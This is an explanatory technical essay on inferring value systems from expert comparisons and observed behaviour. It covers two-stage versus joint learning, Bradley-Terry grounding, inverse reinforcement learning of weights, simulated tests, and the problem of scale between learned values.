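# Learning What Promotes Each Value and How Much Each Value Matters: Two-Stage and Joint Inference of Value Systems

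## What a value system is and why its learning is split in two

A value system is an agent's ranking of its options according to values such as comfort, safety or fairness. The agent may be a person or a program acting for one. Researchers in artificial intelligence try to infer value systems so that a program planning a journey or negotiating for someone will choose according to what that person cares about. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) note in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* that questionnaires often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match real behaviour. They recommend looking at what people do and the reasons they give for it.

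A common description of a value system has two parts: a measure for each value of how far an option promotes it (such as how comfortable a train is or how safe a road is), and a set of weights for how much each value matters to the agent. People can differ in either part. One commuter may drive instead of taking the bus because she cares little about sustainability, and another because he doubts that a half-empty diesel bus is sustainable. An observer who sees only that they both drive cannot tell which reason each has.

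Two-stage learning deals with this by first learning the measures from separate data, then holding them fixed while estimating the weights. Joint learning fits both in one procedure, so data on overall choices can also change the measures.

### Two routes and two values

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) explain the two parts with a small example about driving. In their model, a value starts as just a label, such as "efficiency". A computer can use the label only once someone supplies an alignment function, which takes an option and returns a number that is higher the more the option promotes the value. Together, the alignment functions for all the values considered form the grounding.

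In the example, a driver can take two routes to the same destination. The city route is short but congested and burns a lot of fuel. The highway route takes slightly longer but uses much less fuel. The efficiency score is negative travel time and the sustainability score is negative fuel use, so scores closer to zero are better. The driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, so the weights are 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability.

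| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The highway route scores higher overall, although it does worse on efficiency, the value that matters more to this driver. It scores 0.3 lower on efficiency, which counts double and so lowers the total by 0.6, but it scores 0.8 higher on sustainability. (The city route is better on efficiency alone. A sentence in the paper has this reversed, but the formula beside it is correct.) A weighted sum lets a large gain on the less important value make up for a small loss on the more important one. Some other models of values would settle every choice by efficiency and use sustainability only to break ties.

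Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so researchers usually scale them to sum to one. Here 2 and 1 become 2/3 and 1/3, the totals become about −1.87 and −1.80, and the highway route still wins. It wins whenever the efficiency weight is below 8/11, or about 0.73. The weights can only be interpreted together with the scores they multiply. If both sustainability scores were halved, the same weights would favour the city route.

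The authors define a value system as a weak order, which is a ranking that allows ties. The weighted sum is one way to represent this ranking, and any other formula that produces the same order represents it equally well.

A drive is a series of decisions, one at each junction. A trajectory is a sequence of states and the actions taken in them. The paper models trajectories with a Markov decision process, the standard description of step-by-step choice. It consists of states, actions, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. On a road network, each state is a stretch of road and each action is the choice of the next stretch. A reward is a number attached to a state and an action. Every value has its own reward, so each stretch of road has one score for efficiency and another for sustainability. Adding up a value's rewards along the trip gives the trip's alignment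 with that value.

Suppose the city route has two stretches, with efficiency and sustainability scores of (−0.8, −0.9) and (−1.0, −1.1). The scores add up to (−1.8, −2.0), as in the table. Weighting efficiency by 2 and sustainability by 1 gives −2.5 for the first stretch and −3.1 for the second, which add up to −5.6, also as in the table. The total is the same whether one adds first or weights first. This matters later because it lets the driver's whole value system be expressed as a single reward for each stretch of road, which is what algorithms for learning from behaviour are built to recover.

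### The two tasks and what they assume

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide the learning problem into two consecutive tasks:

1. *Value grounding learning.* For each value, infer an alignment function from information about which options promote that value more. With trajectories, this means learning the value's reward for each state and action.
2. *Value system identification.* Given the grounding and a record of one agent's choices, infer a function that ranks the options as the agent does. With a weighted sum, this comes down to finding the weights.

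The two tasks need different data. For the grounding, experts compare options one value at a time. For example, an expert judges which of two trips was more sustainable, and by how much, regardless of which trip anyone would rather take. For the weights, the researcher needs trips actually chosen by each driver whose priorities are of interest. The authors suspect that records of behaviour will be fairly easy to collect in practice, but that comparisons will be scarce because they take experts' time.

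Either task can be done alone. For example, a researcher who obtained the grounding from a questionnaire could still learn the weights from observed choices. The paper sets a modest standard of success for the weights, requiring only that the learned function produce the same ranking as the agent's own. That is enough for predicting choices, but it gives weaker support for treating an efficiency weight of 0.67 as a fact about the driver, since a weight of 0.5 ranks these two routes the same way.

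This approach depends on several assumptions. The values must be named in advance, so someone has already decided that efficiency and sustainability matter on the road and that scenery, for example, does not. The agents must also understand the values similarly enough for one grounding to represent them all. The paper treats this shared understanding as plausible in some settings but not all. In medicine, for example, people largely agree on what autonomy and beneficence require. Only the weights are left to vary from agent to agent.

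Scores must also add up along a trajectory. This is natural for time and fuel, but less so for comfort. The effect of one frightening junction on comfort may depend on what came earlier in the trip, and a sum over stretches of road would miss this unless the states recorded that history.

The value system must also be a weighted sum with no negative weights, so an agent can be indifferent to a value but can never want less of it. A weighted sum can't represent fixed limits either. For example, a driver who refuses any trip above a certain fuel budget, however fast, is not trading fuel against speed at a constant rate. The authors call this assumption strict and keep it largely because weights are easy to read. A neural network could combine the scores more flexibly, but then nobody could see from the result what the agent cares about.

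Finally, agents must choose by their values, with any other consideration serving only to break ties. This assumption is the hardest to believe of actual people. If someone takes the highway because she knows the way, the algorithm will infer that she cares about fuel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that people may not reason this way, and cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that quick intuition drives most moral judgment. They hypothesize only that the model can reproduce the outcomes of human deliberation well enough, and leave testing this in real settings to future work. Liscio and colleagues report a related criticism of learning from behaviour, that an observer cannot feasibly estimate how rational people are and what they prefer at the same time. Assuming that agents reliably choose by their values avoids this problem because it fixes how rational they are in advance,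 so only their preferences have to be estimated.

### Learning from comparisons and learning from behaviour

The standard tool for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the account given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each item has a hidden strength, and the preferences that people state are a noisy reflection of those strengths. If options A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

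P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(s(A)) shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%. The highway route leads by 0.8 on sustainability, so there is a 69% chance that a judge calls it more sustainable. The city route leads by 0.3 on efficiency, which gives it a 57% chance of being called more efficient. A lead of 3 would give 95%.

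To learn scores, one looks for those that make the recorded judgments most probable under the formula. If 69 judges out of 100 pick the highway route as the more sustainable, the best estimate of the gap between the two routes' scores is the logarithm of 69/31, which is 0.8. The judgments determine only this gap, so scores of 0.8 and 0 would fit as well as −1.2 and −2.0. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the same formula but treat the 0.69 as an expert's rating of how much more sustainable the highway route is, while most users of the model would treat it as the chance that the route is preferred.

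*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single score determines them, only the difference in scores matters, and each comparison is independent of the others and of who made it. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. Splitting a preference into separate values relaxes the single-score assumption less than it may seem to, because each value still gets one score and the weighted sum combines those scores into one number.

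Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward and searches for the behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave two motives for inferring rewards in 2000: to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain a reward from which an artificial agent can learn to act well. They also argued that a reward is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy, which lists what to do in each state.

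Many rewards fit the same behaviour. As *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, Ng and Russell showed that even a constant reward fits any behaviour, because the agent gets the same reward whatever it does. They also introduced the still-common assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation. In two-stage value learning, the value scores from the first stage serve as those features.

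From the driver's one choice of the highway route, an observer can infer only that the efficiency weight is below 0.73. Suppose that on another day the driver takes the faster of two roads, gaining 0.3 on efficiency and giving up 0.5 on sustainability. That choice makes sense only if the efficiency weight is above 0.625. The two trips together show that the weight is between 0.625 and 0.73, a range that includes the true value of 0.67. Trips with other trade-offs would narrow the range further, but trips on which one route is better in every respect would not.

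Real drivers are less consistent than this. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a way to handle the many possible rewards that could explain the same behavior. The method makes each trip's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so better trips are more likely but none is impossible. The learner then picks the weights that make the observed trips most probable. When only two trips are possible, their probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula again, with total scores in place of the scores for a single value.

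### Where the split came from

People separated scores from weights before anyone tried to learn them. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, take this separation from multi-criteria decision making, which ranks alternatives on several criteria. They write a value system as a matrix that scores every alternative under every value, plus a vector of weights, and they let each person have their own matrix.

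The split in the learning problem comes from a different division, the three-step framework for what Liscio and colleagues call value inference. Identification finds the values relevant to a context, estimation works out how each person prioritises them, and aggregation combines the individual value systems into one for the group. They made the framework modular because separate steps define separate research problems, and mapping the links between steps reveals problems that would otherwise be overlooked.

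None of the three steps learns what promotes each value. Liscio and colleagues treat values mainly as items to rank, and in their account, turning values into something an agent can act on comes after inference. They point to existing research on that later step and leave the question of how it and inference depend on each other to future work. In their example, policy makers consult the public about COVID-19 rules, and a software agent notices that the value system estimated for a participant called Amber differs markedly from society's. Liscio and colleagues suggest three explanations: the list of values may leave out something she cares about, the estimation step may have misread her behaviour, or she may dispute that she differs from the rest. They do not separately consider a mistaken idea of what promotes a value. Such a mistake would presumably pass for misread behaviour and be hard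 to tell apart from a mistake about her priorities.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt et al., 2025) describes the grounding of values in a specific domain as an aspect that researchers often overlook. A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew et al., 2026), states that value inference "does not cover" learning how far decisions align with values. The two-task formulation adds this step. It takes the identification step as already done, learns a grounding, and then uses that grounding to carry out the estimation step. "Value identification" in the older framework means finding out which values are relevant, whereas "value system identification" in the newer one means finding an agent's weights.

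Other groups have since adopted the same sequence. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *VACS*, apply it to panels of AI agents that reason through medical, mathematical and security questions. They fit a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons of reasoning traces on each of five dimensions, including conciseness and logical soundness, and then infer each agent's weights from its past traces by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. "Value" here means little more than a measure of reasoning quality. For instance, they define logical completeness as the fraction of required sub-claims that a trace addresses, and they state that "value system" is shorthand for a profile of preferences over such measures.

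### What the split gains and what it costs

The strongest argument for splitting is that it makes agents comparable. If one driver's sustainability score is based on fuel and another's on distance, and both drivers give sustainability a weight of 0.4, we can't tell which of them cares about it more. If everyone shares one grounding, differences in weights reflect differences in priorities, at least to the extent that the grounding is fair. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give this as the practical reason for assuming a consensus on what the values mean.

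Splitting the learning also saves on expert comparisons, which are expensive, because a grounding learned from them can be reused for every agent in the same setting. For a new driver, only one weight per value remains to be learned, and the driver's own trips supply the data.

The learned value system also lets its designers explain choices. A program trained only to copy the driver would take the highway route too, but its designers could not say which value decided the choice. With a grounding and weights, they can say that the highway route gained 0.8 on sustainability and lost 0.3 on efficiency, and that with the values weighted two to one, the gain was larger than the loss. Someone who disagrees can then object to a particular score or weight.

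The drawback is that mistakes in the grounding carry over into the weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning seems to recover agents' preferences adequately once the alignment functions are correct. Suppose the expert comparisons understated how much fuel the city route burns, so that its learned sustainability score is −1.6 instead of the true −2.0. The driver still weights efficiency at 2/3 and sustainability at 1/3, and he still takes the highway. But under the faulty scores, those weights would favour the city route, which scores −1.73 against the highway's −1.80, so the second stage rules out the true weights. The highest efficiency weight that fits his choice drops from 0.73 to 0.57, which makes him seem to care more about sustainability than he does.

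That one trip would not reveal the error, since equal weights explain it. Over many trips, the error might show up as a set of choices that no single pair of weights can fit. Even then, a two-stage procedure can only adjust the weights, because it can no longer change the fuel score.

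## Learning which states and actions promote each value

The understated fuel score in the last example is a mistake from the first stage, value grounding learning. The quality of this stage's scores depends on who makes the judgments, which trips they compare and how the researcher asks the question.

### Collecting the judgments

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that the researcher can consult experts on each value. In their follow-up on whole societies, they instead ask each agent to judge a pair of trips once for every value and once overall. Whether experts or agents are the better judges probably depends on the value. Few drivers know how much fuel two trips used, but a driver can tell better than an engineer which trip was more comfortable. When several people disagree about the same pair, the researcher has to combine their answers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest doing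 this with methods from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one.

The researcher then chooses the trips, which should include bad ones, because a model trained only on fuel-efficient trips has little basis for scoring a wasteful one. The trips should also vary in more than one way. The authors warn that a dataset may tie the wrong attribute to a value by coincidence. If every fuel-efficient trip in the sample is also fast, a reward for speed fits the sustainability judgments as well as a reward for saving fuel, and the mistake appears only on a slow road that saves fuel.

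For each pair of trips, the researcher records a number y between 0 and 1 that measures how much more trip A promotes the named value than trip B. An answer of 0.5 means that the trips are equally sustainable, and an answer near 1 means that trip A is far more sustainable. The method assumes that y follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the true sustainability scores s*(A) and s*(B), so an expert should report the highway route's 0.8-point advantage as 0.69. People don't naturally think in these units, so in practice the researcher has to ask an easier question and convert the answers.

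### Fitting a reward to the judgments

The reward function is a neural network that takes features of a state and action, such as a road's fuel use, and returns a number. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues train a separate reward function for each value with a procedure that they call Algorithm 1:

1. Give the network some initial parameters.
2. Draw a batch of comparisons from the dataset for this value.
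3. For each comparison, add up the network's current rewards along each of the two trajectories, and put the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. The result, q, is the answer that the current rewards predict.
4. Change the parameters slightly in the direction that brings the predictions closer to the recorded answers.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

The distance between predictions and answers is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over n comparisons:

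L = −(1/n) Σ [ y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q) ].

Suppose the network starts by giving the highway and city routes the same sustainability score, so that q = 0.5. With y = 0.69, the loss is 0.693. It falls to 0.619 when q reaches 0.69 and rises to 0.787 if q overshoots to 0.9. The loss is always lowest at q = y, but that minimum is zero only if y is exactly 0 or 1, so a loss that levels off well above zero doesn't mean training has failed.

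The slope of the loss with respect to the highway's score is q − y, which is −0.19 at the start. So the update raises the highway's score and lowers the city's, and the push shrinks as the prediction approaches the answer. (The preprint's listing of Algorithm 1 leaves out the loss's minus sign in the update step. Anyone who copied that line literally would push every score the wrong way.)

A trip's score is the sum of its stretches' rewards, so the push applies equally to every stretch. One comparison can't show which stretch burned the fuel. The network can learn this only from features that stretches share and from other trips that combine the stretches differently.

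### What each kind of data can reveal

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reject learning the grounding from behaviour alone in the first stage, even though comparisons take a lot of effort to collect. Learning from behaviour would require demonstrations by someone who pursues a single value, such as a driver who always takes the most sustainable route, and these can fail to show how the other actions rank. In their example, an agent in one state can take action a, b or c, and always takes a. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for the three actions explain this behaviour, and so do rewards of 3, 1 and 2. The demonstrations leave the order of b and c open because the agent never had a reason to take either. If a road closure later rules out a, the best remaining action is b under the first reward function and c under the second.

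This matters more for a grounding than for a program that only imitates. People with other priorities will often choose options other than the most sustainable one, and the second stage requires a measure of how much sustainability they gave up.

Yes-or-no comparisons fill this gap, since the researcher can ask about b and c. They give the order of the options but little information about the distances between them. If a judge always calls the highway more sustainable, y = 1 and the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows. The loss is 0.049 at a difference of 3 and nearly zero at a difference of 10. The final difference therefore depends on when training stops and how the network's other comparisons constrain the scores.

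A learned grounding can rank every pair of trajectories correctly on each value and still rank some pairs wrongly when the values are combined. For the driver who weights efficiency two to one, the highway ranks first because its lead of 0.8 on sustainability exceeds the 0.6 it loses on efficiency. If the learned lead were 0.5, the highway would still rank first on sustainability, but the city would have the higher total. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore count a learned grounding as equivalent to the true one only if both rank all trajectories the same way under every weighted sum. They prove that this holds if the learned scores match the true ones up to a constant for each value and one scale factor shared by all values.

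Graded comparisons supply the distances. Solving the formula for the gap gives

s*(A) − s*(B) = log( y / (1 − y) ),

so 0.69 translates back into 0.8. The weak spot is at the ends of the scale. An expert who answers 0.54 instead of 0.50 changes the gap by 0.16. An expert who answers 0.99 instead of 0.95 also shifts the answer by 0.04, but changes the gap from 2.94 to 4.60. People can hardly be expected to distinguish 0.95 from 0.99 reliably, so graded answers about very unequal trips are the least trustworthy.

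Where such precise answers are not available, the paper suggests using ratings. A person rates how well each of two trips promotes the value on a scale from 1 to X, and the researcher puts the ratings into the formula in place of the true scores. Ratings of 4 and 3 give y = 0.73. This is much easier for the rater, but the gap between the ratings now depends partly on the scale. Someone who rates two trips 4 and 3 out of 5 might rate them 8 and 6 out of 10, which would raise y to 0.88.

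The researcher could also collect yes-or-no answers from many people and use the share who prefer trip A as y, an option mentioned in a footnote of the paper. Vote shares reflect the size of a difference when smaller differences are harder to see, because more people then get them wrong. They fail when a difference is small but obvious. If one trip takes a minute less and everyone can tell, the vote on efficiency is unanimous and the formula implies an enormous gap.

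### Asking doctors and language models

Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2025) expect people in medicine to agree on what values mean. In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, they plan to learn those meanings from staff at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. They study four established principles: beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice.

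The researchers first talked with three doctors over several months in 2023 and 2024. These conversations produced a list of relevant patient criteria, such as frailty, discomfort and expected survival, and a general formula for beneficence and non-maleficence that adds up how the criteria change after a treatment. Filling in the formula's details was slow, and the result would have reflected the views of only three people, so the researchers designed a questionnaire that other hospitals could repeat.

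First, five professionals review 75 real cases and mark those in which an action might promote one principle at the expense of another. The researchers vary the details of these cases to produce about 150 synthetic ones. Ten doctors and nurses then work through them in two phases:

- In phase one, each participant sees 15 cases with the diagnosis and predicts how the patient's condition will change after a given action.
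- In phase two, each participant sees 45 cases that he or she did not assess before. The questionnaire now shows the predicted changes and hides the diagnosis. For each principle, the participant marks whether the action promoted it, demoted it or did not affect it, or answers "don't know". Three people judge every case.

A search program then tries arithmetic formulas over the patient criteria and looks for the one that best fits the answers, penalizing each additional operation.

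The two phases separate a factual question from a question about what the value means. An expert who compares two car trips on sustainability has to estimate their fuel use and decide whether fuel use is the right measure of sustainability, both at once. If her judgment is wrong, the learned score will be wrong too, and nobody can tell which of the two questions she got wrong. In the hospital design, one person predicts what will happen to the patient and others decide whether that amounts to harm.

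The answers "promoted" and "demoted" also set a zero point, which comparisons can't do because they determine only differences. But these answers don't show how much an action promotes a principle, so the search has to infer amounts from where the answers change from one to the other.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report no responses and no fitted formulas, so their paper offers evidence about how to ask experts and where difficulties arise, but not about how well the answers can be learned. For autonomy, the doctors settled on three norms: inform patients, respect their wishes, and do not coerce them. The medical team must record whether each norm was met, because a formula can't determine this from conversations and consent forms. For justice, the group found no usable variables, partly because judging whether a patient was treated fairly requires knowing how similar patients were treated.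 A reward summed over the steps of one patient's treatment can't capture this unless the states also record what happened to the others.

Language models can supply judgments far more cheaply. The prompts in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) come closest to the question needed for value grounding learning. In one format, a model receives the definition of a target value and two responses to a question, and judges by that value alone which response expresses it more, with ties allowed. In the other, the model grades a response on a scale from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns", with instructions to consider intent, actions and attitudes, since a response can promote a value without naming it. These two formats correspond to yes-or-no comparisons and ratings.

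Some methods use language models to identify which values are involved in a text, without measuring whether an action promotes them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, have a language model score a text 0, 0.5 or 1 on whether each of 19 values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory is at stake. A request for help with clearing a forest would presumably score high on concern for nature, even though clearing the forest harms nature. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), GPT-4o reads everyday dilemmas and names the core value behind each option in one to four words. This produces value labels, which the two-stage method takes as given, but no alignment function.

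Researchers have compared such labels with human judgments. *Growth First, Care Second?* had two annotators review 800 of the model's value assignments, and counted an assignment as correct only if both agreed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh rely on earlier studies, in which model labels matched the human consensus more often than individual annotators did. That is encouraging for a shared grounding, because it is meant to represent a consensus.

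The bigger problem is that all of these models judge what a text expresses. A travel assistant's answer can express strong concern for the climate and still recommend the route that burns more fuel. To judge whether a route promotes sustainability, a model has to assess the trip's effects. Agreement between models and people about wording is weak evidence that they would also agree about those effects.

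### What comparisons can recover in principle

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give two results on how much of the true reward the learner can recover when every judgment is exact. The first, Proposition 1, assumes that the network can represent the true reward, that training reaches the lowest possible loss, and that a chain of comparisons connects every pair of trajectories in the dataset. Under these conditions, the learned score of each trajectory in the dataset equals its true score plus a constant that is the same for all of them.

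The proof uses the fact that q equals y for every pair at the lowest loss. The formula turns equal values of q and y into equal gaps, so the learned gap between any two compared trips is the true gap. Suppose one expert reports y = 0.69 for the highway over the city on sustainability, and another reports y = 0.57 for the highway over a ring road. The gaps are 0.8 and 0.3, so the ring road must lead the city by 0.5, even though experts compared the two only with the highway and not with each other. If the dataset also held two coastal trips that experts had compared only with each other, their comparison would determine the gap between them, but the learner could raise or lower both values by the same amount without changing the loss.

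With real judges, each link in the chain carries its own error, and the errors can add up between trips that are many links apart. Extra comparisons that close loops in the chain would expose contradictions and average out some of the noise.

The authors point out that Proposition 1 applies only to the dataset. Even within the dataset, it doesn't determine the reward for each stretch of a trip. The city route has two stretches, with true sustainability rewards of −0.9 and −1.1. Rewards of −1.5 and −0.5 also add up to −2.0, so they fit every comparison that involves the whole route. But a new trip that uses only the first stretch would then get −1.5 for it instead of −0.9.

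Proposition 3 extends to new trajectories under the strong assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of p known features. Comparing p + 1 well-chosen trajectories with one another can then be enough to recover the reward of every state and action exactly, with no unknown constant.

A small case shows how this works. Let a trip's sustainability depend on two features, kilometres of motorway and kilometres of city street, with true rewards of −0.1 and −0.3 per kilometre. The experts compare three trips:

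| Trip | Motorway (km) | City street (km) | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | −2.0 |

The learner is given only the differences between the trips' scores. Trip 2 scores 0.5 higher than trip 3, and the only difference between them is 5 km of motorway, so each kilometre of motorway must lower the score by 0.1. Trip 1 therefore scores −1.0. Since trip 2 scores 0.5 lower than trip 1, its 5 km of city street must lower the score by 1.5, or 0.3 per kilometre. The learner can use these two rates to score any trip on these roads, including trips no expert has seen. For example, a drive with 20 km of motorway and 2 km of city street scores −2.6.

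Trips are "well-chosen" when their feature totals form a square matrix of full rank, with one row per trip and a 1 at the end of each row. Full rank means that no column is a linear combination of the others. Three trips with 10 and 0, 5 and 5, and 0 and 10 km of city street and motorway would fail this test. Because all three are 10 km long, comparing them would show that a kilometre of city street costs 0.2 more than a kilometre of motorway, but not what either costs. Trips also fail if two features rise and fall in lockstep across all of them, which is the extreme form of the coincidence between speed and fuel that the authors warn about.

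In practice, a researcher seldom knows that the reward is linear or that she has measured the right features, and she may not know which trips to pick. The paper acknowledges this and predicts that real datasets will need many more than p + 1 comparisons. For a neural network with a nonlinear reward, neither proposition guarantees anything about trips outside the dataset, so evidence about those trips has to come from experiments.

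### Tests in two simulated worlds

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 in two simulations where they knew the true rewards. In Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a high-rise building, and the values are professionalism (following good firefighting practice) and proximity (saving lives at all costs). In Roadworld, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network.

| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
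|---|---|---|
| Values | Professionalism, proximity | Sustainability, comfort, efficiency |
| States | 400 combinations of fire, occupants, equipment, knowledge and health | 714 road segments |
| Actions | 5, such as evacuating or containing the fire | Choice of the next segment |
| Reward model | Neural network with three hidden layers | One weight for each of three features |
| Training data | 10,000 pairs from 9,000 trajectories | 7,000 pairs from 2,500 trajectories |
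| Accuracy under fixed weights | 98.7% to 99.5% | 100% |

(The figures for the size of Firefighters come from the journal version by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues; the preprint describes a larger building with 1,200 states and 7 actions.)

The trajectories came from an agent that pursued one value but took a random action 80% of the time, so the data contained plenty of poor behaviour. Each trajectory ran for 50 steps, or fewer in Roadworld if the driver arrived earlier. The pairs formed a chain, as Proposition 1 requires, and each experiment ran with ten random seeds.

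They then drew 1,000 random pairs of trajectories and combined the values using six fixed weightings in Firefighters and ten in Roadworld. For each pair, they checked whether the learned rewards gave the same order as the true ones. They treated totals within 0.04 of each other as ties, which affected fewer than 7% of the comparisons. Because most of the weightings mix several values, the comparison also tests whether the learned distances are about right. In Firefighters, accuracy ranged from 98.7%, when proximity had a weight of 0.8 or 1, to 99.5%, for professionalism alone.

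Roadworld was easy because the inputs included the quantities that define the true rewards. The network for sustainability received each segment's fuel use, comfort cost and travel time, and the true sustainability reward was the negative of fuel use. The three feature weights also had to be non-negative and sum to one, so the network only had to learn to give fuel a weight of 1 and the others 0. By Proposition 3, four well-chosen trajectories could have been enough to learn this, so perfect accuracy after 7,000 comparisons is unsurprising. It is little evidence of how well the method would work on a road network where the relevant quantity has not been measured.

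In Firefighters, the rewards depend on the situation. Preparing equipment earns 0.5 for professionalism if the equipment is not ready, and −1 if it is. Evacuating people earns the full 1.0 for proximity, but its professionalism reward falls by 0.2 with each level of fire intensity, and if the building is empty both values get −1. Any action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated also gets −1 on both. No fixed score per feature can reproduce these rules, so the network has to learn how features interact from totals over 50 steps. Limiting the network's output to the range from −1 to 1 helped, because the true rewards have exactly that range, but a researcher working with real experts would not know it.

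The most important limit on these results is that none of the labels came from people. Every label was computed from the true rewards, with the same formula that the learner uses to make its predictions. The experiments show that the algorithm can recover the true rewards from exact labels, and that it generalizes well to new trajectories in Firefighters, where neither proposition guarantees this. They can't show how it performs with experts who are inconsistent or who mean something different by the value.

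Labels of this kind also cannot reveal a mistake in the definition of a value. According to the written description, evacuating is less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building, but the reward table in the preprint subtracts 0.1 when knowledge is good. A network trained on labels from that table would learn the reversed rule and score better on the test for doing so.

Data from people would also be scarcer. At one minute per judgment, 10,000 comparisons would take an expert about 167 hours, whereas the second phase of the hospital study requires only 450 case reviews. Linking 9,000 trajectories in a chain takes at least 8,999 comparisons, which leaves at most 1,001 of the 10,000 for cross-checking. Having so few cross-checks does no harm when the labels are exact, but it would with human labels.

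The follow-up on societies used more limited data. Its simulated agents answered only "first", "second" or "indifferent", and in Firefighters 15 agents each supplied 100 training comparisons per value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measured coherence, the share of value-specific comparisons that the learned grounding reproduces, averaged over agents. On held-out comparisons, a method that learned from this fixed dataset reached about 86% for both values. A method that kept asking the agents about new pairs as it learned reached 97% for professionalism and 95% for proximity.

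The drop from 99% to 86% has several possible causes, since the follow-up used fewer and coarser comparisons and also fitted the agents' priorities in the same run. The improvement from asking further questions is also hard to explain, because the second method both received more answers and chose what to ask about. It still gives a researcher with limited expert time a reason to save some questions until a first version of the reward shows where it is uncertain or wrong. A version that needs only yes-or-no preferences has been tested on real data about one-off decisions, but not yet on real data about sequences of decisions.

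## Putting the learned values on a common scale

Algorithm 1 learns each value's reward using a loss that doesn't involve the other values, so each score has its own unit. The weights can't be read as priorities without accounting for these units, because the size of a weight depends on the unit of the score it multiplies. For example, if a shopper trades price against quality, her weight on price must be a hundred times smaller when prices are in cents than when they are in euros, even though she cares about money just as much.

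### Same choices, opposite priorities

Suppose the learned score for value i is b_i times the true score, and the driver's true weight on it is w_i. The ranking of options stays the same if each weight shrinks by the factor by which its score grew. The weights that reproduce the driver's choices are therefore proportional to w_i / b_i. Scaled to sum to one, they are

ŵ_i = (w_i / b_i) / Σ_j (w_j / b_j).

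The two routes illustrate how this affects a driver whose true weights are 2/3 for efficiency and 1/3 for sustainability. In this example, the sustainability scores are correct, but the efficiency scores are too large by some factor.

| Factor on efficiency | Efficiency weight | Sustainability weight | City total | Highway total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1.87 | −1.80 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −2.80 | −2.70 |
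| 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −3.73 | −3.60 |

The highway wins in every row. The rows would also give the same preference between any other two trips, because the totals in the second and third rows are 1.5 and 2 times those in the first. We therefore can't tell the rows apart from a record that shows only which trips the driver prefers, however long it is. Yet someone reading the first row would conclude that efficiency matters twice as much to him as sustainability, and someone reading the last row would conclude the opposite.

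Some conclusions do not depend on the choice of units. A weight of zero stays zero, and the driver still trades one thing for another at the same rate. If a true efficiency point is ten minutes and a sustainability point is a litre of fuel, he will spend up to five extra minutes to save a litre, whichever row one uses.

Some comparisons between drivers also remain valid. Suppose a second driver has equal true weights. With a factor of 4 on efficiency, the first driver's ratio of efficiency weight to sustainability weight falls from 2 to 1/2, and the second driver's falls from 1 to 1/4, so the first driver's ratio is still higher. A shared grounding in mismatched units can therefore support the claim that one driver favours efficiency over sustainability more than another does, but not that either driver puts efficiency first. With three or more values, this holds for the ratio of two weights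 but not for a single weight, which also depends on the units of all the other scores.

### When two groundings are equivalent

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that one shared positive factor b and a constant k_i for each value leave a grounding equivalent to the true one, meaning that the same weights still give the same ranking. The proof takes one line:

Σ w_i (b A_i + k_i) = b Σ w_i A_i + Σ w_i k_i.

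The last term is the same for every trajectory, so it cancels when two trajectories are compared. Multiplying every total by the same positive number does not change the order of the totals.

The proposition doesn't cover a different factor for each value, and it couldn't, because different factors can change the ranking. If a trip gains g on the first value and loses l on the second compared with an alternative, a driver is indifferent between the two when w_1/w_2 = l/g. Multiplying the scores by b_1 and b_2 moves the point of indifference to (b_2 l)/(b_1 g), so any driver whose true ratio lies between these two ratios gets the wrong ranking. For example, with a factor of 4 on efficiency and the true weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the city route scores −5.47 and the highway −6.00, so the city route ranks higher.

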